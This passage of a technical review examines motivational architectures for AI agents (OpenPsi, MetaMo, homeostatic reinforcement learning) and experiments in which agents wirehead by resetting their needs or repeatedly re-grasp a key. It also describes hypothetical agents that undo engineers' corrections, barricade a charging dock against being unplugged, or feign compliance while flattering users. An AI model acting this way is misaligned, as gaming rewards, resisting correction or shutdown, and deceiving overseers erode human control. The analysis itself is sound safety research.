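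In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues used the model to control a virtual robot in a game world inspired by Minecraft. They tried three scenarios and judged that the robot's emotions "fit quite well" with the circumstances.

 *OpenPsi* also describes evidence of phase transitions in this setting.

Emotions that fit the situation make the model plausible but not necessarily faithful, because a robot using a lookup table from scenes to emotion words could match them just as well. Testing faithfulness would require changing a need or modulator while keeping the scene the same.

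The name "OpenPsi" also covers more than the psychological model. OpenCog, the open-source AI project that hosts the code, describes it in its repository as a "mashup of two unrelated ideas", one of them a generic rule-based mechanism. Explaining an OpenPsi agent's behavior by its needs therefore requires checking which part selects its actions.

### MetaMo's two overgoals

Lian and Goertzel presented MetaMo in 2025 as a mathematical framework that can be layered on top of a system like OpenPsi. As Mikeda and Goertzel summarise it, the agent's motivational state x consists of its goals G and its modulators M. In each cycle, an appraisal step Ψ evaluates the situation in relation to that state, and a decision step D then selects what to do. The whole update, F = D ∘ Ψ, applies Ψ first and then D.

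Two overgoals influence the ordinary goals and the modulators. *Individuation* is the pull towards self-preservation, a stable identity and staying within safety limits, and it strengthens cautious settings. *Transcendence* is the pull towards exploration, growth and revision, and it strengthens exploratory ones. Individuation alone would make an agent rigid, and transcendence alone would make it reckless.

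*Open-Ended Motivations* traces this pair to Weaver's PhD thesis on "open-ended intelligence", which Goertzel contrasts with reward maximisation. Reward maximisation averages the good and bad scenarios for an action into a single number. An open-ended agent would keep both sets in mind, because thinking about them might lead it to redefine the action or the reward. *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems* gives the example of Nexus-5, an imaginary AI that guides the global economy. It can upgrade itself now, at a 2 per cent risk of destabilisation, or wait and run a comparable risk of destruction by terrorists. Goertzel uses such cases to argue against forcing every value into one target.

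Goertzel also argues that an open-ended intelligence would never cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy its own individuality. In his view, a machine that did this would be more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence. This argument is mostly about how to define general intelligence, and it doesn't make such a machine any less harmful to people.

The overgoals also create problems for interpretability. Individuation combines self-preservation with respect for safety limits, and these conflict when the safe thing is to let someone shut the agent down or rewrite it. A reader who sees "individuation 0.8" can't tell which of the two the agent would put first. On transcendence, Goertzel writes that it will generally be impossible or infeasible to foresee what goals an open-ended intelligence will appear to pursue after it transforms itself. An engineer who can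 read such an agent's current goals may therefore not learn much about its goals after the next big change.

### What the stability condition guarantees

MetaMo's main formal requirement is a contraction condition:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here d is the distance between two motivational states, c is the factor by which one cycle shrinks that distance, and ε is a small allowance for error. Suppose two copies of an agent start 0.5 apart and receive the same messages, with c = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. After one cycle they are at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.42 apart, and after two, at most 0.356. Repeating the step n times gives the general bound:

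dₙ ≤ cⁿ · d₀ + ε · (1 − cⁿ) / (1 − c)

After ten cycles the bound is about 0.14, and it keeps falling towards ε / (1 − c) = 0.1. The copies may never agree exactly, but a small disturbance can't keep growing. If each cycle instead increased differences by 20 per cent, a gap of 0.01 would grow to 0.38 in twenty cycles.

The condition is about the distance between states and does not say which states are good. Let x be the weight an agent gives to its user's welfare, and compare two update rules:

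- F(x) = 0.8x + 0.18, which settles at 0.9
- F(x) = 0.8x + 0.02, which settles at 0.1

Both rules satisfy the condition with c = 0.8 and ε = 0. The second reliably leaves the agent with a low weight on caring about its user. If an engineer notices and sets that weight to 0.9 by hand, it falls to 0.74 after one cycle and to about 0.19 after ten. Because the rule is stable, it undoes the correction, and the engineer has to change the rule itself. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a notice that points to the project's code, describes MetaMo as designed to ensure stability, adaptability and "ethical alignment", but the contraction condition supports only the claim about stability.

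Goertzel has applied the same mathematics to agents that rewrite themselves. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) uses contraction and related theorems to define "metagoals", goals about how an agent's other goals may change. Some metagoals are meant to keep those other goals stable, and others only to limit how fast they change.

*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) extends the idea from changes an agent chooses to damage it suffers. If an agent's goal exists only as a written sentence, deleting that sentence removes the goal. Goertzel says an agent "possesses" a goal if its memories and habits would regenerate both the goal and the goal's control over behaviour. Goertzel proposes to measure this by damaging copies of an agent in controlled ways and timing the recovery, but the experiments have not yet been run.

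This kind of robustness would protect a good value against forgetting and tampering. It would also make editing the written goal less reliable, because the old goal could return after an engineer changed or deleted the sentence. Goertzel asks whether such persistence is goodness or "just stubbornness". To handle risky self-modification, he proposes a checkpoint that compares the disruption from each proposed change with the agent's capacity for repair. A reader commenting on the essay objects that this comparison doesn't judge whether the change is warranted, so the agent could treat a correction to a deeply held value as damage and undo it.

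### A distressed student, in ten stages

Mikeda and Goertzel's design for conversational agents combines OpenPsi's needs and modulators with MetaMo's overgoals. Besides competence, affiliation and legitimacy, the agents have needs for uncertainty reduction, affinity (the quality of being with the user), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. They also keep lasting models of the world, themselves and the user, so a first-time visitor can affect the needs differently from someone who has used the agent for months.

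One of the two example agents, CompanionAgent, guides people through meditation and reflection. Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate the design with a student who opens a session in distress:

1. Perception: the agent picks up signs of distress and retrieves the context of recent sessions.
2. Need estimation: the drives for nurturing, affinity and competence rise sharply, while legitimacy stays normal.
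3. Modulation: arousal, resolution and attention to the outside world go up.
4. Feeling: the agent summarises this state as "concern".
5. Appraisal: it tags the situation as user distress and an emotional opening.
6. Candidate generation: it lists possible acts, including Empathize, GuideBreath and StaySilent.
7. Scoring and selection: a fast process favours Empathize, a slower one favours Empathize-then-GuideBreath, and the agent chooses the latter.
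8. Execution: the agent carries out the act and produces the words.
9. Outcome evaluation: the student responds well, so the agent records a success and becomes more likely to choose this act in similar situations.
10. Governor blending: the agent moves part of the way towards its new motivational state.

The agent chooses a named act, such as empathising, before it writes any text, so a log can show which act it chose. The log can also distinguish a choice to stay silent from having nothing to say, which would look the same in an ordinary chatbot. But a language model may still write a sentence that doesn't match the act, and someone has to compare the two.

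Modulation comes before appraisal so that the agent can interpret the same message differently in different states. The second example, ResearchAgent, uses the same ten stages with different weights and actions. When a user asks it for the literature on sleep and memory, the vague request raises its drive to reduce uncertainty, the feeling is "engagement", and it asks a clarifying question before searching. An engineer could in principle turn one agent into the other by replacing these written settings.

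Some of the definitions need repair before anyone could run them. The strength of a drive is

uᵢ = ωᵢ · φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the need's importance, tᵢ its target, and φᵢ a curve that makes large gaps count for more. Mikeda and Goertzel call nᵢ a deficit, but then a bigger deficit would produce a weaker drive. The equation makes sense only if nᵢ is the current level. With a target of 0.8, a nurturing level of 0.3 leaves a gap of 0.5, and a level of 0.7 leaves a gap of 0.1.

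Even then, if φᵢ rises with the gap, the drive merely weakens once the level passes the target, and nothing pushes the level back down. MicroPsi measures distance from the set point in both directions, which would better suit an agent meant to keep its needs within a range.

The student example has a similar problem. Valence is supposed to be the balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs, but the example gives the agent a "warm" valence just after three needs have become badly unmet.

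### Feelings before the act, emotions after it

Mikeda and Goertzel separate two kinds of affect that they think psychology and AI often confuse. A *feeling* comes before the action and describes the agent's current needs and modulators. It can be mixed, such as mostly concern with some curiosity. An *emotion* comes after the action and classifies the result by whether the action succeeded, who or what caused the result, and how the agent's needs changed compared with what it expected. In the example, the feeling is concern and the emotion is something like relief.

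The emotion has a clear causal role because it drives learning, but the feeling's role is less clear. Mikeda and Goertzel write that feelings "pre-configure the decision process", but their equations for appraisal, candidate generation and scoring don't include the feeling as an input. When they compare the two kinds of affect, they also describe the feeling as a readout that updates nothing directly. Under those equations, an engineer could delete "concern" and the agent would choose the same act. The word may still be an accurate summary of the needs or modulators behind it, but someone who wants to change the agent's behaviour has to edit those needs or modulators.

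What the agent learns from the emotion depends on how it estimates its needs after the student replies. If the student writes "thanks, I'm fine now" just to end the conversation, the agent may count that as successful nurturing and repeat the behavior.

### Does a strong objection work as a veto?

The slower decision process scores each possible act a with this formula:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (Πⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) · Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

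For each goal i, wᵢ is its weight, the C values are considerations in favour of the act, pᵢ is their number, and the D values are discouragements. The formula takes the geometric mean of the considerations, so one high value can't fully make up for a low one. For example, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4. Mikeda and Goertzel write that the discouragements give "veto-like force" to strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety.

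Suppose the distressed student asks for a long breath-holding exercise that the agent's safety rules forbid. With invented numbers, a nurturing weight of 0.7 and a legitimacy weight of 0.3, the comparison with simply empathising comes out like this:

| | Breath-holding exercise | Empathize |
|---|---|---|
| Nurturing: considerations | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Nurturing: geometric mean | 0.9 | 0.4 |
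| Legitimacy: consideration | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Legitimacy: discouragement | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.58 |

The forbidden exercise wins despite the strongest possible objection, because the discouragement removes only the legitimacy term and the nurturing term is enough on its own. An objection entered under one goal can lower an action's score by at most that goal's weight, here 0.3.

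Raising the weight of legitimacy to 0.5 and lowering nurturing to 0.5 would reverse this result, with scores of 0.45 and 0.70, but another objectionable act could still be selected if other goals supported it enough. Multiplying the whole sum by (1 − D) would create a real veto and give the exercise a score of 0. The designers could also enter the objection under every goal, or remove forbidden acts before scoring. Mikeda and Goertzel say they have specified what candidate generation should do more fully than how it should work, so the design does not yet include such a filter.

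The blend with the fast process can weaken the objection further. The fast process acts on the most pressing need with little deliberation, and its share of the decision is

λ = σ(α · urgency + β · arousal − γ · need for resolution)

where σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let α, β and γ all be 2. In a calm conversation with urgency and arousal at 0.2 and a need for resolution of 0.6, λ is 0.40, so the slower process has 60 per cent of the say. In a crisis with urgency at 0.8, arousal at 0.9 and a need for resolution of 0.3, λ is 0.94, and the slower process has only 6 per cent.

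Mikeda and Goertzel partly anticipate this by letting risks to legitimacy increase the need for resolution. Raising that need to 0.9 in the same crisis gives the slower process a 17 per cent share. Even a repaired veto would have limited influence then, unless the fast process also had to obey it.

### What is still missing

Mikeda and Goertzel describe their paper as an architectural synthesis with partial formalisation rather than a complete implemented system. They say the list of modulators isn't settled, the situation tags are a first attempt, and the representation of values and legitimacy needs more formal work. They criticise D2A, a language agent driven by desires, for keeping its desires in text prompts instead of persistent need deficits, but they have no experiment showing that their own arrangement works better.

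They also haven't completed the mathematical link between the scoring formula and MetaMo's stability guarantee. The governor in the last stage doesn't supply it. The governor computes the next state as

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) · xₜ + α · x*ₜ

where x* is the state the rest of the cycle recommends and α, a separate number from the one in the formula for λ, is the size of the step. Individuation makes the step smaller and transcendence makes it larger. Suppose the recommendations double any difference between two copies of the agent. With α = 0.08, a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0108. The copies drift apart slowly, but they still drift apart, so small steps are not enough for a contraction.

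Mikeda and Goertzel worry most that an agent could learn to simulate compliance while it optimises some hidden objective, so they keep the needs, chosen acts, confidence levels and governor limits open to audit. An audit of these variables would catch written drives that had gone wrong, but it could easily miss a problem in the learned components that estimate the needs, suggest the acts and write the text. For example, if a language model rated flattering acts highly under "nurturing", every number in the log could look normal while the agent flattered its users.

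## Homeostatic reinforcement learning: written set points with a learned policy

Homeostasis is how a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to their set points. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a person writes down an agent's needs, their set points and a formula for the drive, and a network learns which actions reduce the drive. The reward at each step is how much the drive has just fallen. This is about the simplest possible hybrid, with needs like MicroPsi's but no modulators or explicit goals, so when the agent's behaviour doesn't follow from the written drive, there are few possible causes to check.

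### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed this scheme as a theory of how animals learn. They treat the body's condition as a point H with one coordinate for each need, and the set points as another point, H*. The drive is a kind of distance between the two:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

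If n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for moving from one condition to the next is

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

D combines all the needs into a single number, whereas the household robot had a separate drive for each one. Suppose the robot needs energy and company, each measured from 0 to 10 with a set point of 8. If energy is at 5 and company is at 6, they are 3 and 2 below their set points. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is √(3⁴ + 2⁴) = √97, or about 9.85.

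| Outcome | New shortfalls | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of charge | 2 and 2 | 5.66 | 4.19 |
| One unit of company | 3 and 1 | 9.06 | 0.79 |

The robot should charge first. If its battery had been at its set point, the same unit of company would have lowered the drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. A low battery therefore makes company less rewarding, even when the robot is equally short of company. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1 partly to get this effect, because hunger suppresses other motives in animals too. The effect comes entirely from the exponents, so someone who reads only the names and set points of the needs won't find it.

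The formula also penalises excess. If a robot is one unit short of charge and its other variables are at their set points, its drive is 1. If it then takes on three units, it overshoots by two, so the drive rises to 4 and the reward is −3.

### Why the agent has to discount the future

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its needs as close as possible to their set points over time. The proof takes a few lines. The discounted total of the rewards is

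R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so if γ is below 1, it can raise R only by lowering the sum in the second bracket, the discounted total of its future drives.

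Suppose the robot starts with a drive of 4 and can reach 0 in two steps, passing through either 1 or 6. With γ = 0.9, the first route earns 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.9 and the second earns 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.4. With γ = 1, both earn 4, so the robot would have no reason to avoid nearly draining its battery along the way. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep it stable.

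The 1999 proof described earlier shows that if the score Φ for a state is −D, adding the bonus Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁ to a task's reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The homeostatic reward is that bonus minus (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁. When designers add the homeostatic reward to a task's reward, the needs can therefore change the best policy only through a small penalty at each step, which is 1 per cent of the drive when γ is 0.99. The effect on how the agent learns can be much larger.

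An agent that looks ahead may also do things that its current needs don't explain. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned to do this too. A household robot might learn to charge past its set point before a long evening of work, and someone who compared only the battery level with the set point would think the robot had a fault.

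### When the agent defends a different set point

Keramati and Gutkin also show how a readable set point can stop matching the level the agent actually seeks. To model binge eating, they assume that very tasty food gives a fixed reward bonus T in addition to the reward for reducing the drive. For a single need, with the drive equal to the squared distance from the set point, they prove that this bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount that each helping adds.

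Suppose designers give the household robot a bonus of 100 for every docking because owners like to see it on the dock. Each session adds 5 points of charge, so the robot behaves as if its set point were 80 + 100/(2 × 5) = 90. The energy need is still defined with a set point of 80, but the network has correctly learned to maximize the total reward, which includes the bonus. An engineer therefore has to read every term in the reward to predict where the battery level will settle.

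Misperception can do similar damage. Animals find food rewarding as soon as they taste it, long before they digest it, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates from taste how much the food will reduce the drive. Saccharin makes this estimate wrong because it tastes like sugar but supplies no energy. Their stability result holds only if the estimates are right on average. A robot that assumed it was charging whenever the dock's light was on would make the same mistake if the dock was broken but the light still worked.

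### Changing a need before and after training

In the 2014 theory, the body's condition stays the same while the agent does nothing, so an agent that has reached its set points can stop acting. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) made the needs drift continuously and added fatigue, so its simulated agent always had something to regulate, and the agent learned to look after itself. According to the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), later agents have learned from camera images, controlled continuous movements and worked on real robots. The review also suggests giving an agent a model of its own body, so that it has to learn only about the outside world. Engineers could then read both what the agent needs and how its body model predicts those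 needs will change.

The clearest evidence that people can control such an agent by editing its drive comes from Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. In their first experiment, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is high or low, and the episode ends in failure if either one stays low for ten steps. Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the agent with the food:

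- One considered only its own need.
- One could also see the partner's energy level.
- One could not see the partner's level, but its drive included the partner's need at half weight: D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner.
- One had both the information and the extra term.

The agents without the extra term rarely passed any food, even when they could see that the partner was starving. Both versions with the term kept the partner alive. The version that couldn't see the partner's level passed food all the time, while the version that could see it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. The results were similar in two larger worlds where agents had to carry the food to each other.

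One written term therefore produced the behaviour its definition predicts, and information alone did not. But Yoshida and Man wrote the term before training, and a trained policy acts on its inputs without using the reward formula. If the household robot's network receives only the battery level, lowering the set point from 80 to 60 will not change the robot's behaviour until it is retrained. Laurencon and colleagues' agent receives the difference between each level and its set point, so an edited set point would affect the network's input immediately. How well the network responded would depend on how well it had learned to handle differences of that size.

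### One network for all needs, or one for each

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an agent with several needs should have several learners. The agent lives on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It sees the nine squares around it and its four need levels. Each level starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. The agent has to learn during a single life of 30,000 steps.

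Both designs use Q-learning, which estimates each action's Q-value, the discounted reward expected after taking it. In the first design, one network learns from the combined drive of all four needs. The second has four smaller networks, called modules, each learning only from its own need. The agent sums the modules' Q-values and takes the action with the highest total. Both designs have about 1.09 million parameters and receive the same inputs. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network and used it for the modules too.

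Learning agents usually start with random actions and reduce them gradually. The single network did better when this phase was longer, up to the 10,000 steps that Dulberg and colleagues tried. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with a random phase of only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the other modules, because it takes the agent to places where they wouldn't have led it.

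In a second test, halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one need level at 20, a value neither agent had seen before. Across 50 runs, the single network lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent was almost unaffected. This is close to a test of controllability, since it changes one need and checks for side effects on the others.

Part of the single network's trouble may come from the drive formula, though. The experiment used n = 4 and m = 2, so when the other needs are satisfied, cutting one shortfall from 2 to 1 lowers the drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. With another need stuck 15 above its set point, the same improvement lowers the drive from √(15⁴ + 2⁴) to √(15⁴ + 1⁴), a reward of about 0.03. If the program kept computing the reward from all four levels, the single network had almost nothing left to learn from. The modules'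 rewards didn't shrink, because none of them depended on the stuck need.

Dulberg and colleagues did not measure interpretability, but separate modules do give an engineer more to read. This invented example has the robot standing in the hall, halfway between the dock and an owner in the kitchen:

| Action | Energy module | Company module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dock | 5 | 0 | 5 |
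| Go to the kitchen | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait in the hall | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Separate modules show that waiting is a compromise between two needs, whereas a single network would show only that waiting has the highest value. The modules also help to explain a possible fault. Ordinary Q-learning values an action as if the same module would choose all the later ones. With a discount factor of 0.8, each module values waiting at 0.8 × 5 = 4, which assumes that the robot will go to that module's preferred place on the next move. But the totals are the same on the next move, so the robot waits again and satisfies neither need. Each value would be correct if its module alone chose the later actions, but this can't be true of both modules.

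The modules are also still neural networks that receive all four need levels, so the energy module's values might depend on the company level in a way nobody intended. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, reports that modular agents satisfied their needs better in a variety of environments.

### The safety argument for wanting enough

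Designers may also prefer needs with set points for safety. Unlike an agent that maximises money or paperclips, an agent with a set point can have enough. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and therefore the incentive for extreme actions. They should also weaken Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target, because the agent stops optimising the measure when it reaches the set point.

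Having several needs strengthens the argument, as long as a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If the robot's score were charge plus company, 10 extra points of charge would offset 10 missing points of company. If the score is minus the sum of squared deviations, missing both set points by 5 lowers it by 50 and missing one by 10 lowers it by 100, so the robot scores higher by looking after both needs. For goals with no natural upper limit, such as profit, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, which also favour balance. Safety objectives should be able to give way a little to performance, but their weight should rise steeply as the violation grows.

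Pihlakas turned these ideas into eight main benchmark environments in a grid world. In "Food Homeostasis", the agent loses points both for going hungry and for overeating, so an agent that maximises food will fail. "Food Sustainability" has food that regrows more slowly when little is left and never regrows once it is all gone. Other environments add drink, then gold, then silver, to test whether an agent neglects its needs to collect treasure, or collects one metal and ignores the other. The last stage tests whether agents share. The environments record hunger, overeating, injury, treasure and cooperation as separate scores, which shows what a badly behaved agent gave up and gained. They also use different layouts for training and testing, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a map.

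The safety argument has a gap, because a set point limits how much charge a robot seeks but not how much effort it spends on securing that charge. A robot designed to keep its battery at exactly 80 per cent can never be completely certain that the charge will stay there. It might barricade the dock so that nobody can unplug it, then reinforce the barricade to make staying at 80 per cent slightly more likely. Its other needs would compete for its time, but it could set another machine to work on the barricade. The design therefore needs a separate limit on effort.

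The argument also concerns incentives, meaning what a perfect optimiser would do under a given reward. Pihlakas writes that agents should not be able to game these environments because the scoring has several objectives and diminishing returns. This does not establish how an ordinary learning algorithm would behave under a bounded reward.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested that question by training agents on two puzzles in a simple grid world. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for solving a puzzle is at most 1 and falls slightly the longer the agent takes.

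Each agent also has three written needs: to see new views, to grasp things and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step while it goes unmet, so its set point is 0. Metoyer tried several growth rates, including 1/160 and 1/40. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent's reward is the decrease in the drive plus the reward for the puzzle. The needs are meant to help the agent solve the puzzle, since grasping keys and opening doors bring it closer to the goal.

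Metoyer then gave some agents a way to wirehead. One of the seven actions normally does nothing. In these runs, taking it set all three needs to 0 at once, without any key, door or new view.

The algebra behind Keramati and Gutkin's stability result also limits what a press can earn. In an episode of T steps, the discounted total of the need rewards is

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

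The drive D is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and no term after D₀ can raise the total. R therefore cannot exceed the starting drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. This limit also applies to agents that press, because a press sets the next drive to 0, which is not negative.

An agent that never solves the puzzle earns nothing else, so 0.75 is also the limit on its total reward. Solving the puzzle earns far more. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step, and an agent in DoorKey presses on its first step and reaches the goal on its seventeenth. It earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640 = 0.976 for the puzzle. After the press, its needs grow for 16 steps, to at most 0.1 each, so the need rewards add up to at least 0.75 − 3 × 0.1² = 0.72. The total is about 1.70 before discounting.

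Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle by searching for the shortest solution and replaying it with the needs switched on. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best solution found had a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout and included one or two presses. Metoyer also calculated the exact best policy on a smaller grid. With slow growth, that policy pressed once at the start and then went to the goal, and the press added only 0.012 to its return.

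### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent learned to solve the puzzle reliably. "Rescaling" is an optional PPO step that adjusts the size of the learning signal within each small batch of experience.

| Puzzle and growth of needs | Rescaling | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
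|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs succeeded when the agent could not reset its needs, compared with 2 of 80 when it could. With slow growth and rescaling on, agents without needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs raised this to 20, but letting the agent reset them lowered it to 1, fewer than with no needs.

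The failed agents acted close to randomly rather than sitting and pressing the button. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes and opened the door in 14 to 17 per cent, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit. They pressed the button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly, below the 14 per cent expected by chance, and on 19 to 27 per cent when the needs grew faster. Yet their needs were almost perfectly satisfied, with an average drive between 0.02 and 0.04. They received 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from satisfying needs, but less than half of the reward they would have received by solving the puzzle.

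Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses about 91 times in 640 steps, which is enough to keep its needs low and earn nearly all of the 0.75. From then on, the agent mostly learns when to press from the need rewards, and the reward for the goal arrives too rarely to outweigh them. Almost every failed agent reached the goal by chance, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but few learned from it.

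In most earlier work on agents that tamper with their rewards, tampering is the best strategy under the reward, so a perfect learner would do it too. The nearest parallel that Metoyer found is a 2026 study by Çağatan and Zhao, in which reinforcement learning locked language-model agents into locally rewarding strategies before the agents discovered safer ones. In one of the study's tasks, however, the exploit also earned a higher reward.

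### A price on each press

A small charge for pressing was enough to bring the task back. These are the results for DoorKey with slow growth and rescaling on:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the puzzle | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

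On the smaller grid, the exact best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114, which lies between the penalty that failed and the one that worked. Metoyer tested no values between those two. Designers could use this remedy only if they knew which action was the exploit and could penalize it. A real robot might have many ways to affect its own sensors, and nobody would have a complete list of them.

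### Picking up the key again and again

Some agents without the reset action found another exploit. They dropped the key and picked it up again, because every pick-up relieved the need to grasp. This happened more often when the needs grew faster. In DoorKey with rescaling on, no run ended this way at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

Even by the agent's own rewards, the habit was worth less than a solution on every layout that Metoyer checked. The agent kept its need to grasp low, but its needs for new views and open doors rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the need rewards added up to between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

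Whether agents got stuck farming the key also depended on details unrelated to the needs. With rescaling off, none of the agents with these needs farmed it. In KeyCorridor, agents made repeated pick-ups early in training, then stopped and solved the puzzle. Knowing every need and its growth rate would therefore not have been enough to predict which agents would get stuck.

The limit on the reward seems to matter. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every event, so that the total reward had no upper limit, all 20 agents kept triggering the bonus even with rescaling off, at about 297 pick-ups per episode.

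### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down the predictions for each round before training began. They covered 23 hypotheses, and the results did not support 9 of them. Several of the failures concern the link between the written needs and the behaviour:

- A formula for how tempting repeated pick-ups should be, based on growth rate, discounting and the size of the reward, did not predict which agents would do it. Lowering the discount factor should have cut the number of farmers to 2 in 10 or fewer. It stayed at 7.
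- Metoyer expected agents to farm because they had settled into the habit before they first found the goal. Starting them close to the goal early in training should have helped, but 10 of 20 farmed with this help and 9 of 20 without it.
- Needs that keep growing should have created urgency and made agents learn faster. Agents whose needs grew at 1/160 first solved the puzzle after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back.
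- At a cost of 0.1 per press, Metoyer expected only 3 of 20 agents to solve the puzzle. All 20 did.
- Repeated pick-ups should have persisted in KeyCorridor too, but they didn't.

The build-up of needs made no measurable contribution to how fast the agents learned, although the design describes it as the reason they act. Metoyer concludes that they learned quickly because they were rewarded once for picking up the key and once for opening the door. "Need to grasp" is a readable name, but the need appears to have worked mainly as a bonus for reaching a subgoal.

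### Whether the formula or the learner failed

The experiments cover only two small puzzles and one learning algorithm, PPO. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a lot for agents whose choices stay close to random. A bug also caused the program to miss door openings in the first episode of each training environment. None of these limitations affects the proof that the needs can never yield more than 0.75.

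Under the written reward, solving the puzzle was worth more than any alternative on every layout that Metoyer checked, with or without the reset, but PPO failed to learn the best policy. The bound removed the incentive to give up the task, as it should under the argument for bounded needs, yet the agents gave it up anyway. Someone who fully understood the drive and worked out the best policy would have predicted that agents with the reset would solve DoorKey, and would have been wrong in 78 of 80 runs. Watching the needs during the run would have misled them further, since low needs were supposed to be a sign of progress.

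The robot with the docking bonus fails for the opposite reason. It charges to 90 because that is the best policy under its total reward, so its designers have to rewrite the reward. For Metoyer's agents, it was enough to change the conditions of learning, such as by adding a penalty for the reset, without rewriting the needs. Engineers can tell the two cases apart by comparing the trained agent's reward with the highest reward possible. Metoyer's agents earned about 0.7 when at least 1.46 was available, so the learner had failed. A search can find the best possible score in a small grid but not in a real household, where an engineer whose robot ignores a need may not be able to tell whether to fix the formula or the training.

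## Symbolic task structures that reward a neural learner

Some of Metoyer's agents kept picking up the same key because grasping it relieved a need at any point in the puzzle. Designers can prevent this by writing down the steps of a task and rewarding the network only for the current step. They then specify the goals, and usually their order, and the network learns through training how to reach each goal.

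### One network sets goals for another

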